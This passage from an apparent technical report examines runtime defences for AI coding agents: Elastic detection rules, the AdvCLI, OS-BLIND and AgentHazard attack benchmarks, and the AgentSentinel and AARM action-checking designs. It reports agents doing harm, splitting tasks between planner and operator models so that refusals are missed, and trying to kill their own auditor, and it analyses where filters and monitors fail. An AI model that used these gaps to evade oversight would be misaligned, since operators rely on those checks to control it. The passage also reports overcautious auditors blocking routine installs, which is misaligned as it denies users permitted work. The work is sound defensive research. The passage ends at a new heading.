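Elastic labels the sensitive-files rule with ATT&CK techniques under Credential Access, Collection and Persistence, and with two ATLAS techniques, Unsecured Credentials and Data from AI Services. The labels apply to the whole rule, so an alert about an edited shell configuration file carries the Credential Access label even if the agent never opened a password file. An operator who set permissions by label would treat editing the configuration file and opening a password file alike.

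ATLAS fits some of the other rules better than ATT&CK does. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* (2025) lists four ATT&CK techniques, among them Modify Authentication Process and Compromise Host Software Binary, but none is specifically about changing an AI tool's settings, which is what the rule detects. ATLAS has an entry for this, Modify AI Agent Configuration. Someone who built a list of forbidden actions from ATT&CK alone could easily leave this action out, although a changed settings file can make an agent run an attacker's commands the next time it starts.

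The same rule shows that relabelling takes time. A copy updated on 6 October 2026 still lists the tactic as Defense Evasion, more than five months after MITRE split that tactic in two.

Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* fits the catalogue even less closely. The rule detects start-up options that turn off permission prompts in five coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Version 1 labels this Impair Defenses, the technique of disabling security tools, but the person turning off the prompts is usually the user, who wants to work faster. Elastic lists approved test environments without internet access and internal scripts that start agents this way as legitimate causes.

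Fishbein found that running agents without prompts was the main risk among the alerts that were neither noise nor attacks, so the rule covers something that matters. But the rule is hard to turn into a forbidden action for the agent, because the user chooses the option before the agent does anything. Elastic advises organisations not to allow the option on production machines.

### What a program's name can and cannot show

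When a rule identifies an AI tool, analysts have more places to look for an explanation. In its guides, Elastic tells them to check the user's recent prompts, the agent's conversation history and any newly installed plug-ins. Knowing which program is involved can also show that an alarming command is harmless. On one Mac, Elastic saw a command that read a secret from the keychain and displayed it. The secret was Claude Code's own access token, and reading it is documented behaviour for the tool.

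The Hacker News suggested treating an agent's process as a reason to make an exception, whereas Elastic treats it as a reason to raise an alert. In both cases, the program's name does not show whose instructions the agent is following.

A list of names also needs constant updating. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can run commands, runs on Node.js, a general-purpose program, so its process is named "node". Elastic therefore has to search the command line for "openclaw" or one of the assistant's two earlier names. Version 4 of the sensitive-files rule did this. Version 8 no longer does, though it covers four tools that version 4 did not. Elastic still has a separate rule for OpenClaw.

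Agents also often work through other programs. If an agent starts a shell and the shell opens a file, the log lists the shell as the program that opened it. Elastic covers this case with a separate rule, *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* (Elastic, 2026). Elastic Defend, the company's endpoint software, records the chain of programs that led to each new one. When Defend raises an alert, the rule searches this chain for an AI tool, so it can connect a suspicious script with the agent that started it several steps earlier.

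When Elastic first published the rule in March 2026, a single alert could trigger it, and it ignored four kinds of alert. By late November it needed at least two different detections under the same AI tool and ignored nine kinds of alert. Its severity is critical, the highest level. Its ATT&CK label, Compromise Software Supply Chain, names one possible cause of the alerts, but the rule's pattern doesn't check for that cause.

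Lists of program names can also be too broad. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) covers only Macs and fires when a listed program contacts a domain that has not appeared in the previous seven days. The list includes npx, pnpm and yarn, which developers use to download and run software packages. Elastic presumably included them because MCP servers use them too, but a developer can set off the rule by running one by hand. Cursor causes a similar problem because it is both a code editor and an agent. If a person edits a shell configuration file in Cursor, the log entry can look the same as if the agent had edited it.

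### The March 2026 tuning

Elastic adjusted four of the rules in March 2026, and its change note lists a noise reduction for each. The note is in a copy of Elastic's public repository, alongside *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026). Elastic's own site also dates that rule's update to 10 March.

| Rule | Noise reduction | What Elastic excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files | 74% | Local State files |
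| Changes to AI tools' settings | 19% | Certain file paths |
| Unusual domains | 34% | More known domains |
| OpenClaw | 99% | Two commands that list devices on the local network |

The OpenClaw rule fires when the assistant starts a shell, a scripting language or one of several common system tools. OpenClaw is largely meant to do these things. Almost all of the false alerts came from two harmless commands. The rule's exception is narrow because it applies only when the whole command line matches.

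Claude's desktop application opening its own settings file seems to have caused about three quarters of the noise from the sensitive-files rule, which is about stolen credentials. Elastic's January version already had an exception for that file in one folder. Version 4 of the rule, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, adds a second folder where Windows may keep the file, which fits the note.

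By version 8, Elastic had extended that exception from Claude's own Local State file to any application's Local State file in the same parts of the user's profile, and from Claude to every AI tool on the list. The main browsers keep their Local State files elsewhere, so the rule still covers them. But the exception now includes other applications' files, which an agent has less reason to open than its own.

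Elastic's original list of known domains to exclude, from December 2025, contained openai.com and anthropic.com but left out some obvious ones, such as chatgpt.com and claude.ai. By version 5, Elastic had added 30 entries, including these two. Some may date from April, since Elastic's *Commit Graph*, a log of changes to the repository, records another round of tuning for the AI rules on 8 April, four weeks after the first.

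The exceptions for settings files grew most. In February, Elastic excluded two file types and a few files belonging to Copilot. Version 10 excludes 13 file types and 21 folder patterns, many of them for caches, logs and temporary files. It is not clear which of these came in March. One folder pattern completely covers a location that the rule still lists as one to watch, so that part of the rule can no longer match anything. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found exceptions accumulating in Sigma over several years, but Elastic's rules were less than a year old.

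The percentages are hard to interpret because the change note does not define noise or give the number of alerts, the period or the number of customers. A 99 per cent reduction could leave 10 noisy alerts out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of a million. The note also gives no count of real attacks before or after the change, so readers cannot tell whether the exceptions hid any.

### A tunnel and a background job on a Mac

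In August 2026, Elastic published a detailed account of the Mac on which Claude Code had opened a tunnel to the internet. Two separate searches had led its analysts to the machine on 23 July. One started from a domain with a bad reputation, and the other from a group of alerts that included Persistence via GenAI Tool, one of Elastic Defend's detections.

The Mac had been producing alerts since 20 July, when Defend flagged VPN software as malicious. Elastic says such verdicts on commercial VPN programs can be noise. On 21 July a script fetched data from an analytics service, and on 22 July the number of programs started by AI tools rose sharply. None of this would have justified much concern by itself.

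On 23 July, Claude Code was running with an option that reduces permission prompts. The table lists the main steps in the order Elastic describes them, with an innocent reason for each.

| Step | Possible innocent reason | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a public tunnel address until it answered, then logged in and fetched spending figures | Testing a web application | Suspicious domain ending |
| Opened a tunnel from the internet to a program on the Mac | Using the application from elsewhere | Suspicious web service |
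| Installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running | Keeping the application available | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
| Looked for related programs that were running | Checking that everything still worked | Process discovery |

Developers do all of these things. Free tunnel services let people show others a program running on their own computer, and LaunchAgents are the standard macOS way to start jobs when the user logs in. One of the jobs in this case ran every 60 seconds to check that the public link still worked.

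The combination was more worrying because an intruder would also want a way into the laptop that survives a restart. The script's repeated attempts to reach the login page resembled malware contacting its controller, although a script that waits for a web page to load has to keep trying. Its status messages were in Russian, which might make an analyst think of a foreign attacker, but a Russian-speaking developer would write such messages too.

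No single rule covered the whole sequence. Only the persistence alert and a low-level rule that records programs started by AI tools depended on an agent's involvement. Analysts had to connect the other steps themselves, and even then the purpose was still unclear. Elastic advises analysts to keep such alerts at high severity and to write down both explanations when the evidence supports both.

An action policy could not wait for the full sequence, because the tunnel would already be open by then. The best time to ask the user would probably be just before the tunnel opens, since that changes who can reach the computer. Installing the background jobs would justify another question. In this session, however, the user had chosen to see fewer questions.

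Elastic also describes three shorter cases from other machines. In one, Cursor tried to extract decrypted passwords from the Mac keychain, apparently looking for access tokens for the project-management service Linear and for MCP servers. In another, Claude Code downloaded an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files. In the third, Claude Code's child programs wrote scripts to a temporary folder and ran them from there.

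### Alerts after the action

Elastic's security software blocked Cursor's attempt to access the keychain, but its rules for AI tools cannot block anything. They search stored logs, typically every five minutes, and raise an alert if they find a match. The sensitive-files rule matches only if the access succeeded. The agent may have finished its task by the time an analyst reads the alert, so the guide recommends replacing any passwords or keys the agent could have exposed.

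Several of the rules would also work poorly as permission rules if used unchanged. If an operator blocked everything the OpenClaw rule matches, the assistant could hardly run a command. Blocking every unfamiliar domain would prevent an agent from doing much web research. Elastic acknowledges in its guide to the domain rule that developers testing new AI integrations will naturally trigger it.

Very little public evidence exists on how often these rules catch real harm. Kseniia Ignatovych, a product manager at Elastic, describes a monthly process that uses customers' data to grade 1,781 rules on noise, speed and threat coverage. The rules for sensitive files, settings files and unusual domains have a medium noise grade, even after tuning. Noise grades help customers decide which rules to turn on, but they don't measure how often a rule detects real attacks.

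The guide to the OpenClaw rule mentions malicious add-ons that tried to steal cryptocurrency and passwords. These add-ons show that the threat is real, but Elastic does not say that the rule caught any of them. When Elastic added the rule for descendants of AI tools on 9 March 2026, an automated check failed because there was no simulated attack to run against it. The developers merged the rule the same day, though they may have tested it in other ways.

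## AdvCLI: a safety test for agents built from the catalogue

Elastic added one of its rules for AI tools without a simulated attack to test it against. ATT&CK can help here because an account of what an intruder did can also serve as a test outline. Testers ask an agent to carry out the technique on a practice machine and record whether it does.

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) used the catalogue this way to measure how well AI models can hack. For example, it based one challenge on a technique under Lateral Movement, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved it. *Code Agent Can Be an End-to-End System Hacker* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focused more on safety, testing whether agents that people use for everyday work would attack a company's computers if the user told them to.

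Luo and colleagues first called their benchmark AdvCUA, then renamed it AdvCLI (for command-line interface) when they revised the paper in 2026. The paper is listed at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under another title, *Your Cursor is Not Secure*. All versions have the same 140 tasks, but the agents and models differ, so a success rate from AdvCLI is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came from.

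### From catalogue entry to test

Each ATT&CK entry lists the kinds of system on which the technique works. Luo and colleagues started with every enterprise technique and kept those that could plausibly work on Ubuntu 22.04, a version of Linux. They then went through these one by one and wrote down harmful goals an attacker could reach with them.

Three experts turned the goals into requests to an agent, with some help from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They carried out each attack themselves in the test environment until it worked, so an agent's failure can't mean that the task was impossible. The table lists the three kinds of task and their average success rates from the revised paper.

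| Kind of task | Number | What the user asks for | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40 | A harmful result, with no method given | 24.46% |
| Technique-level | 74 | A harmful result by means of a particular technique | 46.14% |
| Full sequence | 26 | Several techniques in a row, such as gaining higher rights and then moving to another machine | 18.68% |

The environment has three simulated machines on a private network: an employee's workstation, an administration server and a web server. The agent runs on the workstation. After each attempt, a fixed program checks the result, so the test doesn't rely on another AI model to judge it. For example, if the task was to install something that deletes a folder when it receives a signal, the program sends the signal and then checks whether the folder is gone.

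Some attacks can't take effect in this environment because the simulated machines can't restart or load new parts of the operating system's core. For these tasks, the program searches the agent's output for distinctive code or commands. A match shows that the agent wrote the attack, but not that it would have worked.

The environment also makes attacks easier. The instructions for at least some of the agents included a way to log in to the administration server with full rights and no password. On a well-run network, an intruder at an employee's workstation would first have to obtain that access, so the success rates probably overstate what the same agents could do there.

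### A third of the catalogue at most

AdvCLI's tasks span 10 tactics and 77 techniques. If the 77 are all full techniques, they make up 34 per cent of the 227 enterprise techniques in MITRE's current edition. If they include sub-techniques, they make up 11 per cent of the 706 techniques and sub-techniques combined. The paper does not list the 77, but some of the tasks have sub-technique labels.

Because AdvCLI uses Linux, it excludes everything specific to Windows, including certutil, PsExec and the theft of passwords from the logon process. Four of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time are also missing from AdvCLI's task labels. Two of these, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, mostly cover an attacker's preparations before breaking in. The other two are Discovery, which means finding out about a system, and Impact.

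Those two omissions matter more for agents, which constantly gather information about a system and whose worst mistakes would probably destroy data. Some AdvCLI tasks do end with deleted folders, but Luo and colleagues label them by the method used. For example, a task that installs a hidden trigger for deleting users' files comes under Persistence.

AdvCLI has 74 technique-level tasks for 77 techniques, so it can test few techniques in more than one way. An agent that refuses the one version in the benchmark might still carry out another. Feffer found the same weakness in coverage counts for detection rules. The choice of tasks also doesn't account for how often attackers use each technique. Records of real misuse, such as Anthropic's map of banned accounts, are better evidence of that.

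Some of the labels are also out of date. MITRE's catalogue was at version 17.1 when the benchmark first appeared, and Defense Evasion was the benchmark's most common tactic, with 92 of the 294 labels. MITRE split that tactic six months later, so those tasks need new labels, but the tests themselves still work.

### Which agents and models

The first version tested five agent programs: ReAct (a simple loop in which a model reasons, acts and reads the result), AutoGPT, Google's Gemini CLI, and the command-line and editor versions of Cursor. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and several Gemini 2.5 and Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.1.

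The revision adds OpenClaw, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) with GPT-5.4. It also runs several of the agents on two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and AutoGPT on a third, GLM 5.1. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Kimi's maker have all since released stronger models than any of their own tested in either version of the paper, so the results describe agents from 2025 and early 2026.

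The averages in the table above cover 14 pairings of an agent program with a model and appear to be based on a single attempt at each task. On average, a pairing completed about 34 of the 74 technique-level tasks, 10 of the 40 direct ones and 5 of the 26 full sequences.

Refusals probably explain much of the difference between direct and technique-level requests. AutoGPT with GPT-4o started work on 81 per cent of the technique-level requests but only 30 per cent of the direct ones. A technique-level request may read like a technical job, whereas a direct request names the harm. For full sequences, the agent also has to get every step right.

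"Started work" is a loose measure, though, because Luo and colleagues count any use of a tool after the request, even if the agent only looked around before it stopped or failed. The success rate is a better guide to harm because it depends on the fixed checks.

### Credential access and small numbers

For eight of the pairings, Luo and colleagues also report success by tactic. Credential Access had the highest average, at 56.82 per cent. The next table gives averages calculated from their results and the smallest numbers of tasks that fit the published percentages. A task can count under more than one tactic.

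| Tactic | Average success | Range across pairings | Likely number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | 56.8% | 18–82% | 11 |
| Defense Evasion | 45.4% | 24–59% | 41 |
| Execution | 43.8% | 17–67% | 6 |
| Privilege Escalation | 39.5% | 11–58% | 19 |
| Persistence | 34.5% | 8–48% | 25 |
| Command and Control | 32.8% | 19–44% | 16 |
| Exfiltration | 30.0% | 20–60% | 5 |
| Collection | 18.8% | 0–50% | 2 |
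| Initial Access | 12.5% | 0–100% | 1 |
| Lateral Movement | 12.5% | 0–100% | 1 |

Luo and colleagues say the figure for Credential Access is high because its steps resemble ordinary administration. This is plausible, since administrators often have to read configuration files that contain passwords or check who can log in. It also fits the Sophos data, in which credentials were the most common reason for a block.

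The evidence is thin, however, because with only 11 tasks, one more success raises a pairing's score by nine percentage points. The pairings also differed widely. ReAct with DeepSeek V4 Pro completed about nine tasks, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed about two. The figures for Lateral Movement and Initial Access seem to come from one task each, so they can't support any conclusion about either tactic.

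GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did much less harm than the other models under Persistence and Privilege Escalation, where neither exceeded 16 per cent. But GPT-5.4 completed about seven of the 11 credential tasks. If its developers trained it to recognise attacks, the training worked better against backdoors than against password theft.

### Judging a request by its wording

Luo and colleagues also tested two filters that screen requests before they reach the agent. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, let through 28.75 per cent of the technique-level requests, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a general service for detecting harmful text, let through 83.75 per cent. Both percentages fit a set of 80 requests better than the final 74, so the researchers may have run this test on an earlier list.

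The AdvCLI paper concludes that filtering requests is not enough. The Moderation API was clearly inadequate, though it is a general filter and most of its categories have little to do with computer attacks. Llama Guard 4 stopped about seven in ten requests, so it could be useful as a first check if it let ordinary requests through, but the test included no ordinary requests to measure this.

Both filters received the same text, but for at least 55 per cent of the requests one blocked what the other allowed. This is unsurprising if the text omits the facts needed to judge whether a request is harmful. A request to open a network port or copy a folder to another server describes a method, but whether it is harmful depends on who owns the machines and what the owners have agreed to. The user need not mention these facts and could lie about them.

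### Harmless requests with harmful results

In AdvCLI, the user wants to do harm from the start, so a filter at least has something to detect. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) removes that signal with OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 hand-written tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless. Its 12 categories come from earlier benchmarks and the researchers' experience of risks in everyday computer use, and it does not use ATT&CK.

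In 159 of the tasks, the danger is something the agent encounters, such as a phishing site or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the task looks normal but carrying it out does harm, for example when the agent forwards a document containing passwords to someone outside the organisation. The agents use an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

The test counts a task as harmful only if there is a concrete result. Opening a phishing page counts as safe, but submitting the user's details does not. For pop-ups, the test checks where the agent clicked. For all other tasks, GPT-4o compares what happened with a written description of the harm. Its judgments closely matched those of human experts on the two systems the researchers checked.

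Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0 per cent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0 per cent. The six open models exceeded 90 per cent and never refused. These rates aren't directly comparable with AdvCLI's much lower ones, because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run was. The models and the way they operated the computer were also different. A better comparison is with the researchers' own rewrites of the same instructions. When they made the instructions openly malicious, the harm fell substantially.

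When the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. Refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare, even though that was often when the danger became visible. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that has started a task will stop when the task turns out to be harmful.

Some tasks involved a software project with a malicious setup script. Neither Claude model opened the script before running it, because both relied on the project's written instructions. Rules based on attacker techniques could be more useful here than a filter on the request, because the script's actions, such as sending a secret key elsewhere, may be in the catalogue even though the request and the tool call look normal.

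Dividing the work between models made harm more likely. In some systems, one model plans the task and passes small steps to another model, which operates the screen. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but had carried out as the operator in such a system. It caused harm in 27.9 per cent of these tasks when they gave it the original instructions again, and in 79.1 per cent when they gave it the planner's list of steps.

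The planner also did better when it had to consider more of the task at once. It refused 15 of 80 tasks when it handed over the whole task at once, but only 5 when it handed over two actions at a time. A rule that judges each action separately has no more context than the operator in these systems, so it is likely to miss the same things.

### Reasonable steps that add up to harm

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this problem with 2,653 cases, each combining a harmful goal with a series of steps that look acceptable one at a time. For example, the task may appear to be repairing a faulty program, but the only repair that works does something harmful.

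The researchers based their ten categories on public lists of software weaknesses and earlier research, not on ATT&CK. Several categories still match ATT&CK tactics, including persistence, privilege escalation and data exfiltration. One category, breaches of an organisation's own policies, has no matching tactic, and no general catalogue could list such breaches because policies differ between organisations.

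Feng and colleagues tested three agent programs, Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow, with open models from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families. They did not test Anthropic's own models, so the results for Claude Code are weak evidence of how it behaves for most of its users. Claude Code's success rate on the harmful goals ranged from 20.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B to 82.9 per cent with GLM-4.6.

The rate also varied with the agent program. With the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it was 57.8 per cent in Claude Code, 64.1 per cent in OpenClaw and 74.7 per cent in IFlow. These programs differ in their instructions, tools and permissions, all of which an operator can change without retraining the model.

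To see when the harm appeared, an AI judge assessed what this model had done after each step.

| Agent program | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33.5% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| OpenClaw | 29.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| IFlow | 23.5% | 55.5% | 67.6% |

A test that stopped after the first step would have missed more than half of the harm in OpenClaw and IFlow. The exact figures call for some caution, because this comparison gives Claude Code 43.0 per cent with every step included, while the main results give it 57.8 per cent with the same model. The difference may come from using different samples, since most of the main results are consistent with a set of 1,000 cases.

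Filters missed most of these cases. Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of the filter in the AdvCLI test, flagged 4.11 per cent of them when given only the first step and 27.03 per cent when given every step. Three sizes of a rival filter, Qwen3Guard, flagged no more than 17 per cent when given every step. The low rates with every step are a more serious failure than letting the first step through, which was arguably correct because that step was harmless in itself and another user could have asked for it innocently.

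AdvCLI's full sequences each combine several techniques, but the user asks for the whole attack in one message, so they don't test whether a sequence can be recognised while it happens. ATT&CK provides names for the techniques in a sequence, but recognising the sequence in progress requires software that keeps track of earlier actions. Some run-time defences that inspect an agent's actions do this.

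### Missed harm and wrongly blocked work

AdvCLI does not include legitimate versions of its tasks, which would need much the same actions but serve an acceptable purpose. For example, one of its sequences ends with a script that keeps copying a user's files to another machine. In a legitimate version, the user would ask the agent to keep a backup of those files on the company's server.

Without such twins, AdvCLI can measure only missed harm, the share of harmful tasks that succeed. It has no legitimate tasks, so it cannot measure the share of them that a policy wrongly blocks. A policy that blocked both the attacker's script and the backup would score as well as one that blocked only the script, and so would a policy that refused every request.

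This gap makes one of Luo and colleagues' results hard to interpret. In the first version of the paper, they added a safety reminder to the agent's instructions and reported no significant effect. But in their figures for ReAct with Llama 4 Maverick, success on technique-level tasks fell from 54.05 to 16.25 per cent. The agent may have become better at recognising attacks, or it may have started refusing technical work in general. Telling which would require a set of legitimate tasks. The revised paper reports only the two filters.

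OS-BLIND did check one defence for wrongly blocked work. MirrorGuard, which monitors the agent's screen and reasoning, reduced harm to 16.0 per cent of tasks with the open model EvoCUA-8B, the lowest rate of any defence compared. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks (47 per cent) from another benchmark. Those tasks were few and were not matched to the harmful ones, but the result shows that the defence with the best safety score would have been unusable for much everyday work.

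## AgentSentinel and AARM: checking an agent's action before it takes effect

AgentSentinel and AARM both pause an individual action before it takes effect, compare it with what the user asked for, and then allow or block it. Elastic's rules for AI tools, by contrast, raise an alert after an agent has acted, and a filter on requests has to decide before there is any action to examine. AgentSentinel is a working program with test results, while AARM specifies what such a program must do.

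### How AgentSentinel holds up an operation

A tool call may show only the name of a script and nothing of what the script will do. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSentinel*, therefore let the tool start and watch its effects from inside the operating system. Their program runs on Linux, and they tested it with Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can run shell commands, edit files, and use the mouse and keyboard. A check has up to six steps:

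1. A small add-on in the agent's program tells a separate monitoring server which process to watch. Before each tool call, it also sends the server any new messages, including the user's request and the results of earlier calls.
2. The tool starts. Sixteen probes in the operating system record what the agent and its child programs do, such as starting other programs, opening or deleting files, and connecting to the internet.
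3. If an event counts as sensitive under the current settings, the system suspends the process responsible.
4. An auditor compares the event with a set of fixed rules. If no rule settles the matter, it looks for an earlier approval of the same operation, which may be valid once, for the current task, or for all tasks.
5. If there is no such approval, a language model receives a summary of the task, the suspended operation, and the chain of programs that led to it. The model decides whether the process may continue.
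6. If the answer is no, the system ends the process and adds a security alert to the error message that the agent receives.

In one example, an agent runs a command to stop a process. The command looks like ordinary administration, but the auditor refuses it because the chain of programs shows that the process is the agent itself. Ending a suspended process does not undo its earlier actions, so if a script changed two files before it was suspended, they stay changed.

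The probe settings cover broad kinds of operation and do not describe attacks. Hu and colleagues give only one example of a fixed rule, which stops the agent's child programs from killing the main auditing process. Their instructions to the language model are general and contain no specific detection rules. The paper does not mention ATT&CK. When the fixed rules and earlier approvals do not settle a case, the system relies on the model's judgement of what is dangerous instead of a list.

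### Detection, wrong refusals and delay

Hu and colleagues built a test set of 60 scenarios, each pairing a different task with an attack. In some, a web or database server returns planted instructions. In others, everyday Linux commands contain a backdoor, or the task may lead the agent to install a nonexistent software package whose name an attacker could register. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average across four models.

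The table shows the results with AgentSentinel. The same model ran the agent and acted as its auditor.

| Model | Successful defence | Harmless operation refused | Attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 61.7% | 23.3% | 6.7% |
| Average | 79.6% | 10.8% | 4.2% |

In the remaining runs, the attack failed for some other reason. The paper's list of measures swaps the definitions of false positive and false negative, but its discussion of individual cases makes the intended meanings clear, and the table uses those meanings.

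The models differed much more in wrong refusals than in missed attacks. Most of the wrong refusals involved apt, which is the standard program for installing software on this kind of Linux and needs administrator rights. In one task, the agent had to extract text from a PDF and tried to install a common PDF tool. GPT-4o, as auditor, blocked the installation. When it also blocked the agent from building the tool from source code, the agent gave up. All four models are old, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

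These figures probably understate how often AgentSentinel would interfere with ordinary work. Every scenario contained an attack, so the test did not measure how often it wrongly refuses actions in entirely harmless tasks. Hu and colleagues also counted a run as a successful defence if the agent finished its task despite some wrong refusals.

When the researchers removed the operating system tracing and let the auditor judge only the tool calls and the conversation, the average rate of successful defence fell from 79.6 to 29.2 per cent. The gap might be smaller on another test set, because the researchers designed many of the attacks themselves, and some, such as the backdoored Linux commands, are invisible in a tool call.

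The study also measured how often the filter stops legitimate work, which the AdvCLI test of Llama Guard 4 did not. The filter wrongly refused harmless operations in 33.75 per cent of runs, mostly because it treated normal commands as misuse of a code interpreter.

Hu and colleagues do not give the delay in seconds, because network conditions varied too much to measure it reliably. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 60 tasks involved 525 tool calls and 4,990 suspended operations. Fixed rules settled 56 per cent of these operations almost instantly, and earlier approvals settled 14 per cent. The other 30 per cent went to the language model, which meant about 2.8 questions per tool call. Since a long wait can make a tool fail, the researchers limited the total checking time to 110 seconds. After that, the system only logs what the process does.

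One case bears on whether a clear refusal works better than an unexplained error. The agent had to delete every subfolder with a certain name and tried to do it with a single command. The auditor refused because the command might follow links into important system folders. After reading the alert, the agent listed the subfolders and deleted them one at a time. The refusal was arguably too cautious, since the deletion program ignores most such links, but the agent used the explanation to find a safer method.

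### AARM's four classes of action

AgentSentinel leaves most hard decisions to a model. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) instead asks each organisation to write a policy, and describes how the circumstances of a session may change the outcome under that policy.

| Class | What the policy says | What the context shows | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Never | Not considered | Refuse | Deleting the production database |
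| Context-dependent deny | Allow | The action does not fit the request | Refuse | Emailing an outsider after reading customers' personal data |
| Context-dependent allow | Refuse | The action fits the request | Allow, or ask a person | Deleting test records that the user asked to have cleaned up |
| Context-dependent defer | Either | Too little information, or conflicting signs | Suspend | Replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance period |

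A system can also alter an action before allowing it. It can suspend an action until software or a person provides more information, and it refuses the action by default if none arrives in time. Other actions that don't depend on the suspended action's result should continue in the meantime.

AARM does not come with a list of forbidden actions, but Errico gives examples, including wiping a computer's disk, turning off security controls, sending unencrypted personal data outside the organisation, and connecting to servers that attackers are known to use. Several would fit under ATT&CK tactics such as Impact, Defense Impairment, and Command and Control, but Errico does not cite the catalogue.

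The forbidden class suits only actions that no task could justify, so it leaves out much of ATT&CK. Encoding a file with certutil, for example, would belong in one of the context-dependent classes.

### The session history

To judge whether an action fits the request, an AARM system keeps a record of the session. It begins with the user's original request, if available, and grows with each action:

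Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Cₙ is the record after action n, aₙ is the action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ is what the system infers from them, such as how sensitive the data were. The system applies the policy to the next action together with this record. For example, a rule could block any email to an outside address once the agent has read personal data, even though each action is allowed separately. AgentHazard tests for this kind of harm, which comes from a combination of allowed actions.

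Such a rule depends on knowing which data are personal. AARM accepts labels on the data, automatic recognition of formats, or rules about which tools return sensitive information. If none of these classifies the data, the system must treat them as highly sensitive. This default is cautious, but it could prevent agents from sending much data in an organisation that has labelled little of it.

Errico also recommends, but does not require, a measure of how far the agent has moved from its task. A language model can turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between the original request r₀ and the current action aₙ is then:

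d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cosine(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

The cosine is close to 1 when the two embeddings are similar, so a small d means the action resembles the request. If d exceeds a threshold, the system can request a person's input or suspend the action.

In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing to meet a client. The agent looks up the client's account and reads the client's emails, one of which mentions a competitor's prices. It then searches for information about the competitor and opens its own company's confidential strategy documents. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, and nobody has attacked the agent. Comparing the last step with the previous one would not catch the problem, but comparing it with the original request might.

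This measure can lead to wrong refusals because necessary steps can sound unrelated to the request. For example, an agent asked to "fix the date on the invoice page" may need to install a compiler. Errico gives no general threshold and advises each organisation to find its own by trial, so the rate of wrong refusals would depend heavily on that work.

### Four places to enforce a decision

AARM describes four places where software can check an action. They differ in what the organisation has to control and in what information is available to the check.

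| Place | The organisation must control | What the check can see | Resistance to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | The network | Named tools and their settings, but the user's request only if somebody passes it on | High |
| Code inside the agent's program | The agent's code | The request, the conversation and often the model's reasoning | Medium |
| Operating system | The computer | Programs, files and connections, but not their purpose | Very high |
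| Inside the vendor's service | Only the policy | Whatever the vendor chooses to share | Depends on the vendor |

The gateway covers only tools that the agent reaches through it, so it misses direct shell commands and access to local files. The vendor option is for agents such as ChatGPT that run entirely on somebody else's computers. The vendor would have to pause each action and wait for the customer's decision.

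A check in the operating system cannot meet the specification by itself, because it can enforce forbidden actions but has no access to the request. Errico therefore recommends it as a backstop behind a check in one of the other three places. AgentSentinel uses two of the places. Its add-on collects the conversation from inside the agent's program, and its probes watch the operating system. Its results drop sharply without the probes, which suggests that they can contribute far more than a backstop would.

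AgentSentinel would still not meet one of AARM's requirements. AARM forbids any mode that lets actions go ahead without a policy check, whereas AgentSentinel lets a process continue when a check times out. AARM's rule is safer, but an agent under it would sometimes fail because a check was slow.

### A specification without test results

Errico reports no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how many harmful actions an AARM system would stop, how many harmless ones it would refuse, or how much it would slow an agent down. Errico estimates that simple rules could take less than a millisecond and that computing embeddings might add tens to hundreds of milliseconds, but leaves measurement to later work.

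The specification includes tests of whether a product has the required functions. For example, a tester writes a rule that forbids an action, submits that action, and checks that it did not run and that the system made a signed record of the refusal. A product with a very poor policy could pass this test, because it only checks that the system enforces the rule it was given.

Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, has donated AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. According to the Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a working group there is now developing the specification. The Alliance says that companies that want to claim conformance send the group evidence from a published test procedure for review. Airia (2026), a vendor of AI software, announced in August that its product had passed. The announcement is evidence that somebody has built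 such a system, but not of how well it separates harmful actions from harmless ones.

### AgentTrust's explicit rules

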